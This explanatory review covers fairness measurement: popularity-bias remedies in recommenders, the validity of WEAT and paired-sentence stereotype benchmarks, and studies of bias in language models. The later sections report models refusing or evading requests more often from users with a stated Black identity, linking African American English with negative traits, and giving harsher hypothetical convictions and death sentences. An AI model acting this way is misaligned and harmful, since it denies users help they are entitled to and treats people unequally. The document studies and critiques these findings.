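A service that wants to "reduce popularity bias" might simply recommend fewer hits. Suppose that, on the invented service from the discussion of definitions, women recorded 10 of the 100 hits and 200 of the 800 niche songs. The service cuts the hits' share of recommendations from 80% to 60% and divides each group's recommendations equally among its songs.

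| Recorded by | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Women, hits | 8% | 6% |
| Women, niche songs | 5% | 10% |
| Men, hits | 72% | 54% |
| Men, niche songs | 15% | 30% |

The change doubles niche songs' share of exposure, but it does much less to address the complaint that past discrimination holds women back. Women's total share rises from 13% to 16%, most of the benefit goes to men with niche songs, and women with hits lose a quarter of their exposure. A remedy for discrimination would have to consider who recorded a song as well as how popular it is.

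If the complaint is that users get recommendations that don't fit their taste, the service has to treat them differently from one another. Schirmer and colleagues do this by adjusting a trained recommender's internal calculations. They feed it made-up histories, some containing only popular items and others only niche ones, and average the numbers that each kind produces inside the model. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, that leads from popular items towards niche ones. They then change the model's internal representation x of a user to

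x + λ × e × v

where λ sets the overall strength and e is an estimate of how far the recommendations are from that user's taste. They measure that distance as the share of the user's past items that are no more popular than the median recommendation, minus 0.5. If 90% of someone's past items are below the median, e is 0.4 and the system moves towards niche items. If only 20% are, e is −0.3 and it moves towards popular ones.

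It matters that a method can raise the popularity of recommended items as well as lower it, because on three of the four datasets the original recommender already suggested less popular items than those in users' histories. Methods that reduced popularity for everyone gave many users recommendations further from what they usually choose, although a researcher who objected to popular items as such would have seen these methods as successful.

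Mansoury and colleagues attribute part of the unequal exposure among items to how people rate them. People mostly rate things they like, so high ratings are common, and the researchers found them especially common on popular items. A recommender that learns from ratings can therefore favour popular items both because they have more ratings and because those ratings are higher. To counter this, the researchers convert each rating into its percentile among all ratings of the same item before training. A five-star rating then counts for less on a film that nearly everyone gives five stars than on one that rarely gets them.

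In tests with six algorithms on four datasets of books, films, restaurants and local businesses, converting the ratings this way made exposure more equal with a negligible loss of accuracy. It can't help a service that records only plays or purchases, because there are no ratings to convert. It may also discard useful information, since a film that nearly everyone gives five stars may be very good. The change makes the system fairer if the high ratings exaggerate how much better the popular films are, but not if they are accurate.

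### Fifty rounds of simulated recommendations

A two-week study in a shop cannot show the effects of a feedback loop over years. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) simulated such a loop with eight personalised algorithms and four datasets. In each of 50 rounds, every simulated user received 30 recommendations, picked one at random and rated it around four out of five. The researchers then retrained the algorithm on the enlarged data.

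Recommended items became more popular than the growth of the data could explain. One of the datasets, from the review site Epinions, had about as many users as items, so evenly spread recommendations would have added roughly one rating per item each round. The average popularity of the recommended items rose much faster. Some of the most accurate algorithms also recommended fewer different items as the rounds went on, which left part of the catalogue with no exposure.

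These results agree in direction with Lee and Hosanagar's experiment, but the speed of the effect depends on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated users chose only from the recommendations, whereas real listeners also hear songs from friends, films and the radio. The simulated users also liked nearly everything they picked and never left the service, so the simulation can show that items lost exposure but not that users became less satisfied.

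Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two remedies, one that promotes less popular items and one that matches recommendations to the popularity of each user's past choices. On the MovieLens 1M data, both kept popularity bias lower through all 50 rounds, but only when the researchers weighted them heavily relative to accuracy. On the Epinions data, which has far fewer ratings per user, even heavy weighting sometimes had little effect. A service with sparse data therefore can't assume that a remedy that worked on film ratings will work on its own data.

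## Word embeddings and stereotype benchmarks: measures without a stated harm

Researchers who study popularity bias can count plays and sales, but nobody can directly measure how strongly a language system stereotypes people. Researchers infer it from something they can observe, such as how similar two words' embeddings are or which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to. Social scientists often make inferences of this kind and have methods for checking whether the resulting numbers measure what they are meant to measure.

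### From a concept to a number

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these methods to fairness research. They start with a construct, an abstract concept that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Anyone who operationalises it as income assumes that the two are related in a particular way.

Even measuring height involves assumptions. On dating websites, men exaggerate their height more often and by more than women do, so someone who assumed the errors were random would overestimate the height difference between men and women.

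A good measure has to be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model that gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A good measure also has to be valid, meaning that it captures the right concept and is useful. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds of validity.

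| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive should usually have a higher status score than a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth and education, which also affect status |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same concept? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
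| Discriminant | Does it pick up a different concept by mistake? | A status score that perfectly matched gender would be suspect |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Equal predicted costs did not mean equal health for Black and white hospital patients |
| Hypothesis | Does it support reasonable hypotheses about the concept? | People with lower status scores should tend to have worse health |
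| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Judging teachers by test scores encourages them to teach to the test |

Some constructs, including fairness, have several competing meanings. Jacobs and Wallach ask researchers to state which meaning they are using, though they don't think researchers must settle on one before measuring anything. Without a stated meaning, nobody can check content validity, because there is nothing to compare the measure with.

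### An association test for words

The best-known measure of bias in word embeddings is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do, and psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of association. WEAT replaces speed with the cosine similarity of two words' embeddings, which is higher for words that people use in similar contexts.

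The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

and then compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) ÷ standard deviation of s over all the target words

Suppose X contains two men's names, Y two women's names, A words about careers, and B words about family. The similarities below are invented.

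| Name | Mean similarity to career words | Mean similarity to family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.25 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Joan | 0.20 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

The mean of s is 0.15 for the men's names and −0.15 for the women's, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values is about 0.16, so the effect size is about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. If every value of s were a tenth as large, the effect size would still be 1.9, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A high effect size therefore means the test separates the two lists of names cleanly, even if the associations are weak.

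Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion words from the web. The embeddings associated men's names with careers and women's names with family (effect size 1.81). They also associated white-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones (1.41), and flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones (1.50). With a related test, the researchers found a correlation of 0.90 between how closely the embeddings associated each of 50 occupations with women and the share of women who worked in it.

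These results are strong evidence that embeddings absorb associations from ordinary writing. But a program that associates flowers with pleasure harms nobody, and one that associates nursing with women may only be reflecting employment figures. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues accept this and reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful biases, writing that prejudice is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". WEAT does not measure consequences, so by their definition it cannot distinguish a prejudice from a harmless association.

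### The missing step from association to harm

To connect the associations with harm, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used an experiment on hiring. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name, and applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In the embeddings, the white-sounding names from that experiment were closer to pleasant words. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues presented this as a replication, but no program had screened any applicants, and they had assumed that closeness to pleasant words could stand for an invitation to interview.

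Their other example was a deliberately crude program that rates film reviews by adding up how positive each word is. Since white-sounding names are closer to pleasant words, a review would score lower if a character had a Black-sounding name. This describes a behaviour and part of a mechanism, but not who is harmed. A fuller claim might be that studios read the scores, conclude that audiences dislike films with Black characters and make fewer of them. Each step needs evidence. A real sentiment program, unlike the crude one, learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each word, and might learn to ignore names or to rely on them more.

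When the final version appeared in *Science*, Narayanan said in an announcement from the University of Bath that AI systems "may be perpetuating historical patterns of bias". The concern was reasonable, and he was right to state it as a possibility. But many later researchers changed the embeddings, reported a lower WEAT score and assumed that programs using those embeddings would be fairer.

### Checking the scores against applications

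Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They knew of no earlier research that had confirmed it, although they counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or a version of it for sentences. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, they were testing WEAT's predictive validity.

They trained embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and measured each set with WEAT. They then built the embeddings into a complete program and measured how much worse it worked for one group than for another. To get a range of WEAT scores, they weakened the stereotyped associations in some embeddings and strengthened them in others. They did this by removing up to 5% of the training text, choosing sentences that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, and by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper"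 further apart or closer together in the finished embeddings. Across hundreds of models, they checked whether a higher WEAT score went with a larger gap in performance.

One kind of program identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, but a program that associates farmers with men may choose the nurse. The researchers tested for this error with WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in stereotypically male and female jobs. The other programs detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For English, the researchers labelled 10,000 tweets by hand as targeting men, women or neither.

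WEAT predicted the gap in pronoun errors moderately well for word2vec embeddings, but not for fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. On one measure of performance, the share of hateful tweets that a program caught, the correlation was positive when the researchers adjusted finished embeddings and negative when they removed training text. For Spanish, they found no overall positive relationship for tweets about either women or migrants.

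The Spanish tests also show how a measure can pick up the wrong concept, in this case grammatical gender. An earlier team had translated the English word lists literally, but most of the nouns for both science and art are grammatically feminine in Spanish, such as *ciencia* and *escultura*. Embeddings of words with the same grammatical gender tend to be close together, regardless of stereotypes about women in science. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had to rebalance the lists before they could use the test.

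Vocabulary can explain only part of the difference between the results for pronouns and hate speech. WEAT and WinoBias both use words for jobs, so moving "she" closer to those words directly helps a program with the WinoBias sentences. It is less clear why an association between women and family would affect whether a program recognises abuse of women. However, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with words taken from the application tests. The correlation with WinoBias became moderate to high, but the correlation with hate-speech detection remained weak or absent. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias, on a scale from 0 to 1.

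Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five language models on guessing people's occupations from short biographies. A variant of WEAT correlated strongly with gender bias in the guesses, and scores on CrowS-Pairs, a sentence benchmark, correlated less strongly, but five models are too few to establish much. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of bias inside a model correlated strongly with bias in an application when both were calculated from the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the internal measure used a different dataset (r² = 0.025).

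To know whether WEAT works for a particular combination of word lists, embeddings and application, a developer has to measure bias in the application, and then has little need for WEAT. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend testing the application directly. They still consider WEAT a good tool for studying bias in human writing, such as how newspapers associate women with careers. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) similarly argues that a measure with poor validity for one purpose may still work well for another, while a measure with poor reliability needs a better implementation.

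The experiments used simple embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas current language models give a word different numbers in different sentences. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues thought the result was unlikely to improve with more complex models, but did not test any. A gap in performance is also a behaviour that can lead to harm, rather than a harm in itself. A wrong answer on WinoBias harms nobody, though a program that summarised hospital notes might harm someone if it attached the farmer's symptoms to the nurse. The experiments also tested only programs that classify text, so they can't show whether WEAT predicts how a program depicts women in text it writes.

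### Benchmarks made of paired sentences

After 2019, researchers increasingly tested language models with pairs of sentences in which only one sentence fits a stereotype. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of this kind, measure the percentage of pairs for which a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence. The ideal score is 50%.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) used Jacobs and Wallach's measurement approach to audit four benchmarks, including StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and found that it was often unclear what the benchmarks measured. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) returns to StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Each gives a general definition of a stereotype, but crowdworkers had to decide what it covered. Some might count a true generalisation about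 a group as a stereotype, while others would not.

Two invented pairs show what can go wrong:

- "My grandmother walks slowly" and "My nephew walks slowly". A model that finds the first more likely may simply have learned that old people walk more slowly than young ones. Before calling this a stereotype, a researcher would have to explain what is wrong with expecting it.
- "The Kenyan runner won the race" and "The Belgian cyclist won the race". The pair changes both the nationality and the sport, so a preference for the first might only mean that the model has read more about running. Even if nationality explains the preference, the stereotype is flattering, and the benchmark would need to state whether flattering stereotypes count and whom they harm.

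Faulty pairs can hide large differences between models. Suppose a benchmark has 60 sound pairs and 40 faulty ones. Model A chooses the stereotypical sentence in 48 of the sound pairs and 20 of the faulty ones, while model B chooses it in 38 of the sound pairs and 30 of the faulty ones. Both score 68%, although A chooses the stereotypical sentence in 80% of the sound pairs and B in 63%. Removing the faulty pairs would fix this, but identifying them requires a definition of stereotyping.

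A model that understood nothing would reach the ideal score of 50% by choosing at random. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a survey in which methods that improved scores on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs sometimes also changed the models' general language ability. A better score may therefore mean that a model stereotypes less or that it has become worse at telling likely sentences from unlikely ones. Averaging can also hide opposite faults. A model that always preferred stereotypes about women and always rejected stereotypes about men would score 50% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each.

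### Whether a depiction needs a later effect

A defender of these measures could reply that a stereotype can be a harm in itself, and that the measures were never meant to predict lost jobs. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image-labeling software, argues similarly that these systems do harm by helping to reproduce social hierarchies, casting some groups as inferior.

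Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) develop the argument for language systems in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory separates what someone does in saying something from the effects of saying it. "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and one effect may be that somebody passes it. Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasure as things a system does with words, and the harm as an effect. They hold that one effect, strengthening a harmful hierarchy, happens as soon as the system produces the text. Changes in people's beliefs may come then or later.

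They also define the three behaviours more precisely than earlier researchers had. A stereotyping statement presents a group's members as alike and different from other people, and treats some trait as the mark of a true member, as in "Gay men are not very masculine". A demeaning statement lowers a group's standing by presenting it as different, without treating any trait as a mark of membership. An erasing statement ignores differences that matter to people, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

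The defender's reply is convincing about text that people read. If a chatbot tells a bisexual teenager that bisexuality isn't real, it has treated him badly whether or not he later loses anything. The reply is much less convincing about WEAT, because users never see the embeddings inside a program. It is also not very convincing about the paired benchmarks, because a model may assign a higher probability to "Women drive badly" than to "Men drive badly" without ever writing either sentence.

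It is also hard to accept that text strengthens a hierarchy as soon as a system produces it. If a program writes an insult and deletes it before anyone reads it, no group's standing seems to change. It is more plausible that text strengthens a hierarchy only when someone reads it, and that could still happen without anyone losing a job.

To test a claim of representational harm, a researcher would have to show that a system produces certain depictions when people use it, and that they fit a stated definition of stereotyping, demeaning or erasure. People who know the group depicted should help judge whether they fit. The researcher would also have to explain why the depictions are wrong. The claim would fail if the system rarely produced them outside the test, or if informed judges did not think they fitted the definition.

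Corvi and colleagues describe a 2024 taxonomy in which Jennifer Chien and David Danks define representational harm by its effects on people's minds, such as stress or a changed view of their own identity. To establish these effects, a researcher would have to study the people who read a system's output, not just the output, and ideally compare them with similar people who read something else. A claim that a system makes the public more prejudiced needs the same kind of evidence.

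*An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023) starts by defining the harm it measures as a model's systematic association of marginalised groups with negative perceptions and stereotypes. It also lists the groups it covers, including Black Americans, women, Muslims and people with disabilities. The definition and list make clear that the paper takes an American perspective and concentrates on negative associations. But it treats the association itself as the harm, so it still needs an argument linking a model's associations to what people read.

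### Counting demeaning text

Wallach and colleagues propose a procedure for building such measures that separates four things researchers often conflate: the broad concept with all its meanings, a specific definition of it, the instrument that measures what the definition describes, and the resulting measurements. They argue that researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument, so nobody outside the team can tell which meaning the instrument captures.

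The main example is text that demeans people. A team first chooses the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then uses research on language to list patterns that demean these groups, such as comparing them to animals, objects or diseases. Each pattern's count is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the text's score. After defining the score, the team chooses who will count the patterns and writes their instructions. Linguists may be better at spotting the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that linguists miss, and crowdworkers cost least but may need more training.

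The main advantage is that people who can't read code can criticise the definition before anyone builds the instrument. Someone might point out that the list leaves out slurs or should include calling disabled people "inspirational". Wallach and colleagues also consider the consequences of using the score. If a company suppressed all text with a high score, it might block a disabled user who asked for help writing about insults she had received.

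Adding up the patterns is a moral choice that gets little attention in the example. Two mild comparisons count for more than one call to treat a group like animals, and a team that disagreed would have to weight the patterns differently. A precise definition can also build in a political position. Corvi and colleagues' examples of erasure include the statement that a group "shouldn't get special treatment" because of some characteristic. Someone who thinks fairness means applying the same rule to everybody would call that a principle of equality. Because the definition is written down, this person can at least identify the disputed entry and ask for a score without it.

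Wallach and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal, including that it would take a lot of work. They agree, but argue that any real improvement in testing would too. That is a fair reply to researchers who publish benchmarks for others to use, but it is less helpful to an employee who has to test a product this week.

### What people who test products need

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 engineers, researchers and consultants for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*. Between June and August 2024, they asked participants how they tested products built on language models, such as chatbots and search engines. The participants knew of many published tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two had used any one test. Five said they could not use any of the tests because none was useful for their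 work.

All the participants had rejected tests that they thought were invalid or didn't fit their product. One found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Another kept finding rows in public benchmarks that made no sense, and began to doubt the rest. A participant who tested software for workplaces needed examples of what happens at work. Half were also uncomfortable using public datasets because the answers might have been in a model's training data.

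Some participants couldn't act on the results. One got a number and had to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Harvey and colleagues suggest that designers publish typical scores for comparison and explain what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8. Typical scores would show whether a product scores worse than others, but all the products might be unacceptable. To set a limit, someone has to decide how the score relates to the treatment of actual users and how much bad treatment is tolerable.

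Better definitions would not remove every obstacle. Some participants could not send customers' data to outside tools or lacked the time to look for published tests. Several gave low priority to harms they did not know how to fix, so a valid test might still go unused. One participant, whose company preferred a short list of cases that its product must always pass, did not know how to turn a large benchmark into "the 30 cases that should not fail".

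The interviews can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues emailed 73 people they did not know and interviewed only one of them, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated with published tests. Hanna Wallach co-wrote this study, the position paper, the speech-act taxonomy, *Measurement and Fairness* and the 2021 audit, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues provide separate evidence for part of the diagnosis. Their experiments show that a popular measure often failed to predict what researchers had assumed it would.

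## General-purpose language models: defining bias without a single task

The participant who tested workplace software knew what kind of examples to look for. The companies that train large language models know less about what to look for, because people use the same model for thousands of tasks, such as writing emails, screening job applications, explaining test results and telling stories to children. What someone could lose depends on the task, so a precise definition of bias seems to need to specify one.

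*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general-purpose language model can't be made fair across all its uses. One reason is that different uses can require opposite treatment of the same information. A lender may want a model to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor needs it to take sex and pregnancy into account. Developers also can't simply delete such personal details from the training text. If a sentence says that a woman found a trip to South America easy because she had grown up in Portugal, deleting the mention of Portugal removes the explanation. The argument is conceptual, not a mathematical proof, and it leaves open whether a model can be fair in one particular use.

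### Whether reasoning makes a model fairer

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and researchers have disagreed about whether this reduces bias. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) explain that the earlier studies measured different kinds of fairness on different tasks. In 2025, Sanchit Kabra and others reported that models trained to reason showed less stereotyping on standard benchmarks. The same year, Xuyang Wu and others found the opposite using questions designed to bring out stereotypes. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave a reasoning model a hiring task and found that interview rates differed by 10–12% across race and gender. All three findings could be true of the same model, since a model that gives fewer stereotyped answers may still treat job applicants differently.

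Pan and colleagues ran three open models with and without reasoning. They turned records from three public datasets into short descriptions of people and asked whether each person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would default on a credit card. Every description came in two versions that differed only in the person's sex or race. The researchers counted a flip when the model answered "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. They also measured the group gap, which is the difference in the share of "yes" answers between the two sets of versions.

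| Pairs of descriptions | No flip with reasoning | Flip with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No flip without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Flip without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508, so the share of pairs that flipped rose from 1.7% to 8.6%. The share rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The group gap grew in four combinations, shrank in four and stayed about the same in one, and it never changed by more than 3.5 percentage points.

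The two measures can disagree because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the group gap. When the task was to predict reoffending, reasoning created 344 flips in the model Qwen3. In 170 of them the model predicted reoffending only for the white version of the defendant, and in 174 only for the non-white version, so the gap hardly changed. In another model, QwQ, reasoning created 351 flips, but in 269 of them the model predicted reoffending only for the non-white version, and the gap grew. Someone who believes a defendant's race should never change the prediction would object equally to both models, while someone concerned that non-white defendants carry more of the burden would object mainly to QwQ.

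The totals may make reasoning look worse than it is. Nearly all the pairs agreed before reasoning, so it had far more chances to create flips than to remove them. Reasoning removed 90% of the existing flips and created new ones in 8.6% of the pairs that had agreed.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is due to sex or race. Pan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at ten points and made the models answer early. In the pairs where reasoning created a flip, the answer to one version usually stayed the same while the answer to the other gradually changed, and the average gap between their probabilities of "yes" grew from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 at the end. Long reasoning might magnify any small change of wording. The directions of the flips fit that explanation fairly well, since only the man or white person got the "yes" in 1,638 of them and only the woman or non-white person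 in 1,870. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two sentences, and counting the flips would help separate the two explanations. If this produced just as many flips, the models would be unreliable for everybody, which is a serious fault in a court or a bank but a different one from discrimination.

### Race stated outright and race implied by dialect

Research on toxicity classifiers had already shown that a person's dialect can affect a score even when race isn't mentioned. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested twelve language models for the same effect, the newest of which was GPT-4. The researchers borrowed a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave each model tweets in African American English (AAE) and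 in standard English, including 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations, and measured how likely the model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

GPT-4's top words for African Americans included "intelligent" and "ambitious" when the prompts mentioned them directly, but its top words for people who wrote in African American English (AAE) included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Training on human ratings of a model's answers seemed to have improved only the descriptions of African Americans who were mentioned directly. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the top words for them rose from −0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which did. For AAE speakers, it was −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, which was not a significant difference.

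Hofmann and colleagues also had the models make hypothetical decisions. The models matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of standard English speakers.

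Hofmann and colleagues call the stereotypes representational harms and the decisions evidence of "substantial allocational harms". The second label is too strong, because nobody lost a job or went to prison. They acknowledge that they constructed the tasks, and they describe how screening software that reads applicants' social media posts could plausibly cause a real loss. To establish an allocational harm, researchers would have to test such software on applicants.

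In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5, label short texts about people, a task closer to real use. One experiment varied only the person's name, and the other varied only the dialect. All 19 models called people with typically Black names "hireable" more often than people with typically white names, by 3 percentage points on average. All 19 also called people who wrote in AAE hireable less often than people who wrote the same thing in standard English, by about 30 points. An auditor who varied only the names would report a small advantage for Black applicants. The dialect result comes from 15 pairs of invented introductions, so the 30-point gap may not carry over to real applications, which many AAE speakers would write in standard English.

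Bias can also depend on whether a model judges texts separately or side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap between dialects was larger when a model was given both versions of a tweet together, as it might be when ranking candidates, although this did not hold consistently for other versions of one of the models. Naming the dialect widened the gap further. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found, but the earlier study named African Americans rather than a dialect. A developer may have trained a model to speak well of African Americans without changing how it rates a text labelled as AAE.

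### Refusals and corrections

All these studies concern people whom a model describes or judges. Two others from 2026 concern the people who use one.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) asked two small open models to respond in one sentence to about 2,200 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. The request was worded in six ways. Three included a profile saying the user was Black, white or Singaporean. The other three had no profile and were written in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

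One model, Gemma, was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user whose profile said he was Black than one whose profile said he was white. The other model, Qwen, never refused. Haq and Saldías call refusal an exclusionary harm, because the user doesn't get the help that others get. They also report that refusals almost disappeared when the request was in dialect, which they call a "dialect jailbreak". However, their counts suggest that leaving out the profile would account for the whole drop. About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 requests with the Black profile, compared with 116 in African American English and 95 in standard English when there was no profile.

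The result for profiles still matters, because some chatbots store facts about their users. Haq and Saldías point out that someone who once mentioned their race might get worse service in later conversations without knowing why.

Their second concern is exposure harm, or showing people more hostile or less filtered text. They used a classifier to estimate how negatively each response depicted people compared with the original Wikipedia text. Responses to AAE requests were more negative than responses to standard English ones, but only by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It is also doubtful that this is a harm. In one example, the models told users with a Black or Singaporean profile that a politician had been in "legal trouble", but told users who wrote in dialect that he had been convicted of corruption. Many people would prefer the second answer. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that people disagree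 about this, and suggest that users might choose how cautious a model should be.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses a different complaint, that a model may replace a writer's voice when it continues or edits their writing. The researchers split real AAE tweets in two and tested which endings six open models rated as more probable. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six gave "I'm going to stay in my room" a higher probability than "Imma stay in my room". Across the whole collection, all six gave standard English endings a higher probability, even when the tweet began in AAE. Spelling may explain part of this, because when a word has several spellings, each one is harder to predict. The results were more mixed when the researchers asked the models to choose an ending. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 split its choices about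 evenly, and Gemma-3 chose AAE 63% of the time.

These tests don't show how often a writing assistant rewrites what a user has typed. The moral objection to such rewriting is clearer, though it depends on what the user wants. Earlier research cited in the paper found that Black users were hurt by such corrections and wanted to decide when a model uses AAE. But the same standard English ending would be welcome in a cover letter. The researchers also found a way to push a model towards AAE by adjusting its internal calculations, which raised the share of matching endings by 18 to 24 percentage points. A company that applied this to everyone who seemed to write in AAE would again take that decision away from users.

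| Study | Behaviour | Harm that could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A prediction changes with a person's sex or race | A borrower or defendant gets a worse decision (allocative) |
| Hofmann and colleagues | A model links AAE with insulting words and harsher decisions | Software demeans AAE speakers (representational) or costs them jobs (allocative) |
| Haq and Saldías | A model evades requests from users with a stated race | Some users get less help (quality of service) |
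| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | A model prefers standard English endings for AAE text | Writers lose their own voice (representational) |

These papers all use the word "bias", and three of them are about the same dialect, but a developer who fixed one of the problems they describe would have no reason to expect the others to improve.

### Whether abstract tests predict realistic ones

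Developers often check a new model with a few general benchmarks, hoping the results will apply to whatever people later use it for. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) tested whether they do for stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. They call the usual benchmarks "trick tests" because researchers design them to elicit biased answers, not to resemble what a user would ask.

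Their abstract tests used the pronoun task from WinoBias and a task in which a model completed phrases such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. The realistic tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do a certain job, a profile of an imaginary customer for product designers to use, and a short exercise for people learning English.

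Lum and colleagues applied the same three measures to both kinds of test. In the writing tasks, for each of 40 jobs, let m be the share of texts about a man, f the share about a woman, s the share that fit the stereotype for that job and a the share that go against it. The measures are averages over all the jobs:

neutrality = mean of |m − f|

skew = mean of (m − f)

stereotype = mean of (s − a)

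Suppose there are only two jobs, engineer and nurse. A model that always writes about male engineers and female nurses scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype. A model that writes only about women scores 1 for neutrality, −1 for skew and 0 for stereotype. Despite the name, a high neutrality score means that a model is far from neutral. Both models score 1 here, so the neutrality score alone doesn't show whether a model repeats the stereotype or never mentions men.

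The study covered seven models from two families. Among the three sizes of Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. Applying the three measures to three realistic writing tasks gave nine more comparisons, and the middle model was the least biased in only two of them. A model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three of the nine on average. In the other family, the abstract and realistic results showed a similar lack of agreement.

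Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tests. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories might write skewed customer profiles, so replacing an abstract benchmark with a single realistic one would not solve the problem.

The study tested only seven models, all now old, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship. It covers one kind of stereotype, and the researchers wrote the prompts instead of collecting them from users. But the burden of proof lies with those who use a general benchmark to vouch for a product, and the result fits the earlier finding that bias in word embeddings often failed to predict bias in applications. The realistic tests also do not establish harm. Lum and colleagues worry that biased stories could limit what children think they can become, but they counted pronouns and did not study children.

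### Three ways to proceed

Lum and colleagues conclude that researchers should define and measure bias separately for each use. Anthis and colleagues agree, but their support is not independent, since Lum and Anthis worked on both papers. The main objection is that there are too many combinations of uses, groups of people and characteristics such as race or religion for anyone to test them all.

Much of that work can fall to whoever deploys the model. A company that sells hiring software knows that the software ranks applicants, so it can test for bias in that task without testing unrelated uses of the model. It has to test the finished product as well as the parts, because two components that each pass a fairness test can still be unfair in combination. One example is the neutral job advertisement that reached fewer women because other advertisers outbid it.

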